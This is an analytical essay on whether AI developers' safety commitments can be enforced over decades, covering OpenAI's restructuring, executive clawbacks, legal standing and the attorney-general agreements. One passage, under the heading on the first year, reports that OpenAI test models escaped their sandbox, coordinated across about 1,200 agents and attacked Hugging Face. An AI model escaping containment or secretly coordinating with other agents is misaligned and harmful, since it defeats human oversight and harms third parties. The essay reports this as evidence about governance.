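As part of the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price. It pays only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year (10<sup>1/15</sup> ≈ 1.166). The Foundation's 26% stake was initially worth about $130 billion, which implies a company value of about $500 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price would bring that value to about $5 trillion, even if OpenAI issued no new shares.

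The higher the price above the threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but, as Transformer noted, did not say how many shares the warrant covers. Mowshowitz made the same complaint in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. OpenAI also did not give the set price in dollars or say what would happen if another company bought OpenAI before 2040 or if the parties wanted to change the terms. Without those details, outsiders cannot work out what the warrant is worth or how strongly it might influence the Foundation.

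The long wait helps safety in one way, because a disaster that ruined OpenAI in 2035 would make the warrant worthless. But the warrant would not lose value from harm that appeared after October 2040, or from harm to the public that left the share price intact. It also encourages gambling. If the share price stood at nine times its starting level in 2039, a risky release that might double or halve the price would look attractive, because the warrant would pay nothing if the price stayed where it was. The Foundation's ordinary shares would lose value if the gamble failed, which should make the Foundation more careful. Still, it is odd to give the Foundation a bonus for rapid growth when it has the power to halt an unsafe model.

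### Could executives' pay depend on later safety?

Bank regulators have used dates to make people wait for their money until the results of their decisions are clearer. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both banks collapsed. Many countries then required banks to defer part of senior bankers' bonuses, so that the banks could cancel unpaid portions if losses or misconduct came to light. Some also required clawback, which recovers money the bank has already paid.

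| Rule | How long pay is deferred | How far back recovery can reach |
|---|---|---|
| UK, senior managers at large banks | Seven years until October 2025, four since then | Seven years from the award, or ten during an investigation |
| EU, senior managers at significant banks | At least five years | Set by each bank's policy |
| US, executives of listed companies | No general requirement | Three financial years before the company had to correct its accounts |

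Boards do sometimes recover executive pay after misconduct. Wells Fargo's board recovered or canceled more than $180 million of it after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, but the misconduct had gone on for years by then.

The evidence on risk-taking is mixed. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that US banks were safer in the financial crisis if their chief executives had more wealth in pensions and deferred pay relative to shares, but cautious banks may have been more likely to pay this way in the first place. A laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England in 2018 found that the threat of losing a bonus reduced risk-taking, but that the effect weakened when participants had to hit a high target to earn one. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst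 and Opp, 2022) concluded from a theoretical model that moderate deferral can improve risk management but that very strict rules backfire.

Making executives hold their shares for longer is not enough to protect a safety pledge. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. An AI disaster could fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer, so its share price would be an even poorer measure of safety than a bank's.

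An AI version would also have to cover far more than bonuses. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on November 20, 2026, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Losing a deferred bonus of a few million dollars would hardly matter to them. The company could instead have an independent custodian hold some of the founders' existing shares for a fixed period. This would not work for Altman if, as reported, he received no equity in OpenAI's restructuring, but it could cover other senior staff.

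Executives should lose the shares for misconduct, such as hiding a failed safety test or knowingly breaking a published framework. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as the condition, since a reckless executive would probably be lucky for many years. Nasdaq's rules already require Anthropic to recover some executive pay, but only pay that depended on financial results, and only after the company corrects its accounts, so an executive who hid a dangerous test result would normally keep all of their pay.

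The holding period would need to be longer than in banking. If a developer released a model in January 2027 and a hidden defect in it killed people in 2039, even the UK's ten-year clawback would have ended two years earlier. A 15-year hold would cover that case, and OpenAI has accepted a 15-year term for the Foundation's warrant. Executives would object to waiting so long, and some might move to a competitor without the rule. A legal requirement for all large developers would therefore work better than a promise by one.

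An outside body, not the company, should decide who forfeits shares. The company's directors might forgive a valued colleague, or threaten a critic with forfeiture, as OpenAI's exit terms allowed. The forfeited shares should go to a fund for victims so that neither the company nor its other shareholders profit from the decision.

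## Who may sue, and what happens when that changes?

Most people whom a broken AI safety commitment might harm cannot sue over it until the harm occurs, even if no time limit has expired. Standing depends on the court, the kind of promise, and usually the law in force when the claimant sues, which may have changed since the company made the promise. A developer that makes a commitment in 2027 therefore cannot say who will be able to enforce it in 2040.

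The rules on who may sue can even change during a lawsuit. Until November 2004, anyone could sue a business on behalf of the public under California's unfair competition law. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property. A disability rights group was already suing the Mervyn's department stores for leaving too little room for wheelchairs between displays, and it claimed no loss of its own. In *Californians for Disability Rights v. Mervyn's* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the new limit to the pending case. The stores' duties to their customers had not changed, but the group could no longer use that law to enforce them without a loss of its own.

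### Federal courts require an injury

A claimant in a US federal court must show that a concrete injury has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from checks on endangered species. Two of their members had traveled to see crocodiles in Egypt and elephants in Sri Lanka, and hoped to return "some day". The Supreme Court held that this hope was too vague to show an imminent injury. A statute allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not remove the injury requirement.

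*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made it harder to sue over a feared harm. Lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government would intercept their calls to clients and sources abroad. Some had paid to travel to meet people in person instead. The Court counted five uncertain steps between the law and an intercepted call, and required an injury that was "certainly impending". It added that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. In a footnote, the Court conceded that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm.

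In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses, and the US Supreme Court let those people claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files. People who face a serious and imminent risk of future harm can ask a court for an order to prevent it, but they cannot claim damages for the risk alone.

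A parent might learn in 2028 that a developer skipped a promised test of whether its model could help someone build biological weapons. The parent would be injured only if the model had that ability, somebody got past its other safeguards and built a weapon, and an attack reached the parent's family. If the parent sued, a federal court would almost certainly dismiss the suit, even if the developer admitted skipping the test.

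Combined with a statute of repose, this rule can prevent a victim from ever suing. If the family lives in Tennessee and the developer first sold the model in January 2027, the ten-year cut-off for product claims falls in January 2037. If an attack then harms the family in 2039, it is too late to sue under the state's product liability law, and the family could not have sued before the attack because it had no injury.

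A customer whose contract promised the test is in a better position to sue, particularly if it can show it paid more because of the promise. State courts may also be more open to such suits because the federal injury rule does not bind them. California courts, for example, let residents seek an order making a public official perform a clear duty of public importance. A resident could probably use this to obtain the yearly summary of AI safety incidents that SB 53 requires from the state's emergency office. But because the order enforces public duties, it would seldom apply to a private developer. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

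### Who can enforce a charity's promises?

Members of the public usually cannot sue over a charity's broken promises, so the law traditionally left enforcement to the attorney general. Courts later also let the charity's own trustees sue, and people with a "special interest", such as members of a small group the charity was set up to help.

Donors had a harder time suing. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its second Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, expressly excluded the settlor, the person who creates a trust, from those who could sue to enforce a charitable trust. Section 94 of the third, published in 2012, expressly includes the settlor. A donor who could not have enforced a gift in 1960 might therefore be able to do so today. Long-term commitments can gain people who can enforce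 them as well as lose them.

The January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman* applied the newer approach to a leading AI developer. OpenAI (2025) had argued in an October 2025 motion that donors could sue only if they had a right to get their property back, a right Musk had said he lacked. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in several steps (order on FindLaw).

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue over its plans. The court saw no reason why private suits could not supplement the attorney general's power. It also remarked, without needing to decide the point, that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes have an interest in the trust.

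The next case, *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), involved a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and sued when UCLA did not appoint a suitably qualified person. A California appeals court let the case proceed. OpenAI said that this donor had kept a right to the money, but the judge pointed out that the money would have gone to another medical school, not to the donor.

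The judge then relied on section 94. OpenAI objected that no California court had adopted the section's rule on settlors, and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. She answered that California courts use the updated Restatement as guidance on trusts and need not adopt it one provision at a time. She also found that Musk had a special interest, because he kept the right to advise on how his gifts were used and had some evidence that he had attached conditions to them.

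The last obstacle was that Musk had not given the money to OpenAI directly. Some of it went through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. The rest went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and takes a tax deduction immediately, but can still advise the fund on which charities to support.

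In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), the Ninth Circuit had held that a donor could not sue a fund of this kind over its fees. The judge distinguished that case on three grounds:

- Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money, and not the fund.
- He relied on a right to advise that he had kept and used.
- The trial judge in *Pinkert* had separated that case from those in which a donor sues to enforce a condition on a gift.

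She added that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts with much less enforcement.

I find the ruling more persuasive on donors in general than on intermediaries. OpenAI argued that the settlors were the funds and YC.org, because they owned the money when they passed it on and Musk had accepted terms stating that he no longer controlled it. The judge's best answer was the practical point that nobody could identify an occasion when an intermediary had failed to send Musk's money where he directed.

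OpenAI also argued that, because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, California's statute on suits against charities did not cover it. The judge disagreed because OpenAI operated and held its charitable assets in California. The ruling could matter to other developers, since many incorporate in Delaware and work in California.

### What is the ruling worth now?

The order settled that Musk could sue but left for trial whether a charitable trust existed, and the case then failed because he had sued too late. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* called the question of donors' standing "unanswered". That overstates the uncertainty in Musk's case, but the question is still largely open for other donors, because a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges and California's courts can reject a federal judge's reading of California law. Another donor could cite the order,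 and a judge might find it convincing.

Federal appeals courts must check that a claimant met the federal injury test before they consider anything else, so on appeal the Ninth Circuit may have to decide whether giving through intermediaries kept the claimant from meeting that test. It could still affirm the result on timing without deciding whether California law lets donors sue.

Few people could benefit even if other judges follow the order. According to OpenAI's motion, the company received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and Musk gave $38 million of that, or about 29%. The other donors would have to show that they gave for a specific purpose, because under the Restatement a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust that a donor can enforce. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts. Donors to future AI charities can avoid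 this problem by writing the safety condition, and their right to enforce it, into a signed gift agreement. Philanthropy Roundtable has also promoted a model bill in several states that would give donors standing to sue.

### Depending on an elected attorney general

The public relies on an attorney general to enforce most charitable promises and the penalties in SB 53. The office does not have to wait for an injury, can demand documents, and may have ten years to protect charitable assets. But it can decline to act, and courts will seldom question that decision. Musk failed to get California's attorney general to join his case and applied unsuccessfully to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name, according to the OpenAI motion.

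Refusing Musk may well have been right, since he owned a competitor. But the same official controls both routes, so a claimant with no commercial motive could also be refused.

Money also limits what states can enforce. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), a survey by Lott and colleagues, counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities in state offices across the country. A state suing a leading AI developer would have to pay for technical experts and years of lawyers' time while also handling fraud, pollution and consumer complaints, and the developer, if large, could easily outspend it.

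California limits its attorney general to two four-year terms, so at least four people would hold the office during a 30-year commitment. Any of them might choose not to enforce it, because they campaigned on bringing AI jobs to the state or regard a predecessor's case as a distraction. But a new attorney general may also pursue a breach that the last one ignored, if the limitation period has not expired.

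### What shareholders can do

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the stated benefit gives directors no duty to members of the public. Only shareholders who hold enough stock can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

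At an unlisted company, the claimants must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The table shows the effect at a company worth $500 billion, about OpenAI's implied value when it restructured in October 2025. The Texas row uses the highest threshold the state allows.

| Type of company | Shares that claimants must hold | Fraction of the company |
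|---|---|---|
| Delaware public benefit corporation, unlisted | $10 billion | 2% |
| Delaware public benefit corporation, listed | $2 million | 0.0004% |
| Texas corporation with the maximum threshold | $15 billion | 3% |

A stock market listing therefore cuts the Delaware threshold by a factor of 5,000. At Anthropic, which has been listed since November 2026, about 23,000 shares would have been enough at the November 20 price. The engineer in the earlier example, with $3 million in vested shares, could meet the threshold at a listed company but would need billions of dollars more in shares at an unlisted one. Percentage thresholds also become harder to meet as a company grows. An investor in a startup worth $50 million needs only $1 million of its shares to hold 2%.

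Delaware has already tightened this rule once. The Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) applied the ownership threshold to derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. A 2020 amendment extended it to every kind of action to enforce the balance, so small shareholders can't avoid it by suing in their own names.

In a derivative suit, the claimant must normally have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, and must keep them until the case ends. Someone who first buys Anthropic shares in 2030 could not bring such a suit over a decision from 2027. A takeover can also end the suit, because it usually turns the claimant's shares into cash or shares in another company.

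A shareholder who meets all of these requirements still faces a legal test that is very lenient toward directors. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a board read a detailed memo on outside testing, debated it and voted to stop the tests to save money, a court would probably uphold the decision. The law requires the company to report to shareholders on the public benefit only every two years, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that. Delaware courts usually apply a three-year limit to claims against directors, so a shareholder who first learns of a decision from the report might have little more than a year left to sue.

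### Delaware and Texas narrow shareholder suits

In March 2025, Delaware passed SB 21, which had more effect on what shareholders can achieve by suing than on who may sue. It mainly concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. For example, the controlling shareholder of an AI developer could make it buy computing power from another of his companies at an inflated price, and the developer could cut its safety team to pay the bill.

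Under earlier Delaware rulings, a controlling shareholder with a personal stake in a deal normally had to prove that the deal was fair. If either an independent committee of directors or a majority of the other shareholders had properly approved it, the claimant had to prove that it was unfair instead. Only approval by both groups spared the deal from a full review of its fairness. Under SB 21, approval by one group now protects most deals, although a deal to take a company private still needs both, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. SB 21 also defines control more narrowly. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most directors now needs at least a third of the voting power before a court can find that they control the company.

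The law also limits the documents that shareholders can demand before suing. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes this as a curb on "vexatious" demands. Shareholders can now generally see formal records such as board minutes and papers, but seldom emails. This may hurt a lawsuit over safety more than the new rules on deals, because minutes rarely record that executives ignored a warning. Much of the evidence in *Musk v. Altman* came from emails and private notes.

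SB 21 applied to past transactions unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025, as Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* explains. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, sued six weeks after the law passed. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid its majority owner in a $117 million deal for a wind project. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law, including its effect on earlier deals, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026).

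Texas went further in May 2025 with SB 29. According to the law firm Sidley, it lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, and unlisted companies with more than 500 shareholders can opt in. Texas law matters for AI because SpaceX, which has merged with Musk's xAI, moved its legal home there in 2024.

The first test came from Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares. He complained to the board in April 2025, as a shareholder normally must before suing. SB 29 then took effect and Southwest adopted the 3% threshold, so Gusinsky needed about 14.7 million shares to sue (Jones Day, *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims*, 2026). On March 17, 2026, a federal judge permanently dismissed his suit (Gibson Dunn, *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative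 Suits*, 2026).

Gusinsky argued that he had complained to the board before the new bylaw. The judge held that a lawsuit starts only when it is filed, according to Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law*, a favorable account from a firm whose lawyer helped draft SB 29. This too is one trial judge's ruling, and other courts may disagree. But it suggests that a board can receive a complaint, raise the threshold and then hold the shareholder to the new one. For an investor relying on a Texas company's safety commitment, the bylaws may therefore have changed by the time a breach comes to light.

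### Suing now to protect the future

Climate cases show how courts can hear claims about harm decades away. In *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), young people challenged a climate law that set emissions targets only up to 2030. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the law let the country use up most of its remaining carbon budget by then, so later governments would have to restrict people's freedom drastically. The claimants would probably still be alive when that happened, so they could sue in their own names rather than on behalf of people not yet born. Parliament responded by raising the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65% and bringing forward the date for climate neutrality to 2045.

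In *Held v. Montana* (2024), 16 young people challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". The state's supreme court held that the claimants had standing to sue even though everyone in Montana faced the same changing climate, and struck the law down.

In *Juliana v. United States*, by contrast, the plaintiffs lost in federal court. Twenty-one young people sued to make the government prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that some of them had suffered injuries that government policy helped to cause. But it ruled 2–1 that they lacked standing, because designing and supervising such a plan was a job for Congress and the president. The case ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

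The remedy sought explains much of the difference between the two American cases. Montana's judges in *Held* only had to strike down one law, while the *Juliana* claimants wanted a court to oversee national energy policy for years. A challenge to a law that forbids officials to consider AI risks would resemble *Held*, and a demand for a national AI safety plan would resemble *Juliana*.

*Neubauer* is harder to apply to AI. Scientists can estimate how much carbon the world can still emit, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI risk, so a court could not easily show that a weak law today will force harsh restrictions later. All three cases also concerned what governments had done, so none of them would let a citizen enforce a company's own safety policy.

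### Should more people be able to sue?

Defenders of narrow standing argue that elected officials should settle disputes about risks everyone shares, because a judge sees one case at a time and may know little about AI. Broad standing would also encourage competitors to sue for commercial advantage, or lawyers to file weak claims in the hope of a settlement. If every holder of 100 Southwest shares could bring a derivative suit, the airline would have up to 4.9 million potential claimants. A badly prepared early case can also set a precedent that hurts people with stronger claims.

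These reasons justify screening claims, but not leaving a duty with no practical enforcer. If a safeguard exists to prevent a catastrophe, waiting for an injured claimant defeats its purpose. A 3% threshold at a $500 billion company can also block strong cases, because it requires $15 billion of shares. Apart from the founders and the largest corporate investors, the shareholders with that much are mainly big fund managers, who seldom sue the companies they invest in. In *Holt*, the court addressed the same worry about harassing lawsuits by letting a small group of people with a real connection to the charity sue, while still excluding the general public.

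Legislatures can also create enforcers who pass the federal injury test. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of any money recovered. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that such a person passes the test because the government has transferred part of its claim to them, and the government's injury is enough. Congress could allow similar suits for penalties under an AI safety law, so an engineer who discovered a skipped safety test could sue even if the attorney general was too busy. A court might strike down that provision, since a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that such suits unconstitutionally give private people the powers of a public official. The engineer would also have to sue before the government's time limit expired.

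## How long do OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general bind it?

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware have no end date. But their most important term, that a nonprofit controls the company, lasts only until the nonprofit's board decides to end it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. Bonta supervises charitable assets held in California, and OpenAI had incorporated its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in Delaware. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments on safety and governance.

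### What California's memorandum requires

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties" (paragraph 27). OpenAI therefore cannot rewrite its promises alone, the way Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause. But Bonta or any later attorney general can release OpenAI by consenting in writing, since the memorandum does not require a judge's approval, a hearing or public notice.

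The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, whose holder appoints and can remove all the directors of the for-profit company. These shares are separate from the Foundation's financial stake, so it could sell that whole stake and still choose the company's directors. Paragraph 2 guarantees the Foundation's control only "so long as" it holds the Class N shares, and lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up.

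| Paragraph | Commitment | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors | The Foundation's board gives up the Class N shares |
| 7 | The company needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change, such as a new mission or a sale of major assets | The Foundation's board gives up the Class N shares |
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | An amendment to the company's charter, though this might breach the memorandum |
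| 11 | The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | A change to the committee's powers, with advance notice to the attorney general |
| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to major changes | No set end, but it has little effect once the company no longer needs the Foundation's consent |
| 27 | The memorandum as a whole | Written consent of the Foundation and the attorney general |

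On safety and security issues, Paragraph 8 lets OpenAI's directors consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. This removes the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. If delaying a risky model would cost $10 billion in sales, they may not count those lost sales as a reason to release it. But they could restate many commercial reasons in terms of the mission, for example by arguing that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead and leave humanity worse off.

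The mission's wording makes that easier. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. Paragraph 8 is also weakly drafted, because it records that the company's charter "contains" the rule. A director who secretly weighed profits would therefore clearly break the charter but might not break the memorandum.

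The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. Under paragraph 11, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its power over models still in testing is less clear. The memorandum gives the committee an approval right over the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but leaves the details to a separate contract and a 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published.

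### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking a term. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI's consent to that court is useful because it settles where a dispute over the memorandum's terms would be heard. In a May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) had mentioned arguments over how far his authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied, and the memorandum does not settle all of them.

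A court order would have been stronger than the memorandum. If OpenAI broke one, a judge could hold it in contempt and fine it until it complied, and the parties would normally need the judge's permission to change the terms. Under the memorandum, the attorney general must first file a lawsuit and prove a breach. If the ordinary limitation period for written contracts applies, the attorney general has four years to file.

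The memorandum also does not give the public an express right to enforce it. California courts are reluctant to infer one from a government contract. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, and residents sued when the companies did not provide the promised jobs. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the government's contracts, even though the jobs were meant for people like them.

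Who the parties are may matter more over several decades. The agreement is between the Foundation and the attorney general, but many of its paragraphs describe what the for-profit company will do. The Foundation can make the company keep those promises while it appoints the company's directors. If it lost that power, the attorney general would have an agreement with a charity that could no longer make the company comply.

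The attorney general kept his other powers. Under paragraph 28, he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so he can still sue under charity, consumer or nuisance law. He promised not to object to the restructuring itself, on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information.

### Delaware's version

Delaware Attorney General Jennings secured nearly the same commitments as California in a Statement of No Objection. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they include the mission-only rule, the safety committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of significant governance changes. California's memorandum also commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state, which Delaware had no reason to ask for.

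California's document is an agreement between two parties, while Delaware's is an official statement that Attorney General Jennings issued on condition that OpenAI made the commitments. The Foundation's directors also owe duties under Delaware law, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings could therefore sue over a disloyal decision even if it broke none of the listed terms.

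Having two enforcers makes the commitments more durable. If a future attorney general of California released OpenAI from the memorandum, Delaware's version would remain.

### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, assessed 20 of the commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because there was no public evidence to the contrary. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the resources the company must give the Foundation, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. For the other four, the evidence was mixed or missing, or the deadline had not arrived.

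Most of the evidence on the mission-only rule came from a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. About 1,200 AI agents had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

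This is good evidence of poor oversight, but weaker evidence of a breach of paragraph 8, which is about how directors make decisions. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether the safety committee played any part, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need board papers or emails showing that directors had considered the matter and let money influence them.

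The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested delays to two model releases, and that its requests for information had held up others. Yet its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. In March 2026, OpenAI announced additional hires for the Foundation, including people to run philanthropy, finance and operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

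OpenAI maintains that the structure works as promised. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) states that the nonprofit "remains in control", and OpenAI says the committee governs safety practices across the organization. After the attack, the company had the committee oversee its investigation, paused some training until it met stricter security standards, and promised to update its Preparedness Framework. These steps count in its favor, although the framework was supposed to be ready before such a dangerous model existed.

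OpenAI met one deadline with about six weeks to spare. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board, and on September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, accepted that this met the requirement but pointed out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the board of the company, which the Foundation is supposed to supervise.

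### California sues under other laws

In May 2026, before the attack, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI urged Bonta to revisit the agreement and check whether the Foundation was independent enough, according to the Economic Security Project. He opened a formal investigation after the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

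On November 16, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

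Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which lets officials ask a court to end a danger to the public. He did not need the memorandum for either claim. Unfair competition law provides penalties, which the memorandum lacks, and he can win a nuisance case without proving what OpenAI's directors were thinking. So far, the memorandum's paragraph reserving his other rights has been more useful to him than its detailed safety terms.

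The complaint also casts doubt on the memorandum's arrangements for sharing information. Under paragraph 18, OpenAI must make senior executives available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and must provide "timely information about its operations". If Bonta's account is right, neither those meetings nor his subpoenas gave him the information he needed.

Delaware is not a party to the case. Jennings had warned after the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

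Both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, with new terms starting in January 2027. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still in office on November 22, when he defended the lawsuit in his newsletter. A change of attorney general would not end the memorandum, because Bonta made it on behalf of the people of California. But a successor could settle the lawsuit, stop monitoring the commitments, or agree to terminate them.

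### The Class N shares and the stock market

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing on June 8, 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The planned listing has made the Class N shares controversial. Some critics fear that new investors will not understand how much power the Foundation has, and others fear that the Foundation will lose that power.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) want the SEC to make OpenAI explain the risks to investors. They note that the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price, and that the company's charter does not define the "safety and security decisions" that the Foundation controls. They also argue that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value in the restructuring, so a court could order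 the company to give it more shares. But Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, which weakens that argument.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thinks there is little to preserve. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony about delayed releases is some evidence against his view.

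Shareholders can already put pressure on the board. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, although shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation cannot use it to remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. When the Foundation owned 26% of the shares, owners of about 90% of the remaining shares would have had to vote together to remove a director against its wishes (0.667 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.90). If new share issues reduced its stake to 10%, owners of about 74% of the remaining shares would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but directors might become wary of delaying a profitable model.

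### If the Foundation gives up control in 2035

Suppose OpenAI is a listed company in 2035 and investors complain that the Foundation's control is holding down the share price. The company offers the Foundation $20 billion for its Class N shares, which it would then cancel. Most of the Foundation's directors favor the sale, arguing that the money would pay for medical research and that a higher share price would bring the Foundation's warrant closer to paying out.

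Paragraph 2 lets them decide. The attorney general's consent is unnecessary because giving up the shares does not terminate the memorandum.

Whether giving up the shares requires notice is less clear than it should be. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to "a change of control" of the company, or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors, but it does not mention giving up the shares. If the company amends its charter to abolish that class of shares, the notice requirement clearly applies. If the Foundation hands the shares back, OpenAI could argue that this involves no charter amendment, and that nobody has taken control because thousands of investors now share it. A court would probably reject that argument, since the Foundation would have lost the control that the memorandum was written to protect. Not For Private Gain also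 reads the requirement broadly, as covering any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights over the company.

Assume OpenAI accepts that it must give notice, and does so on a Friday evening.

| Date in 2035 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, March 2, 6 p.m. | California's attorney general receives the notice, too late for it to count that day |
| Monday, March 5 | The notice counts as filed, and the 21 days begin |
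| Monday, March 26 | The Foundation can complete the deal |
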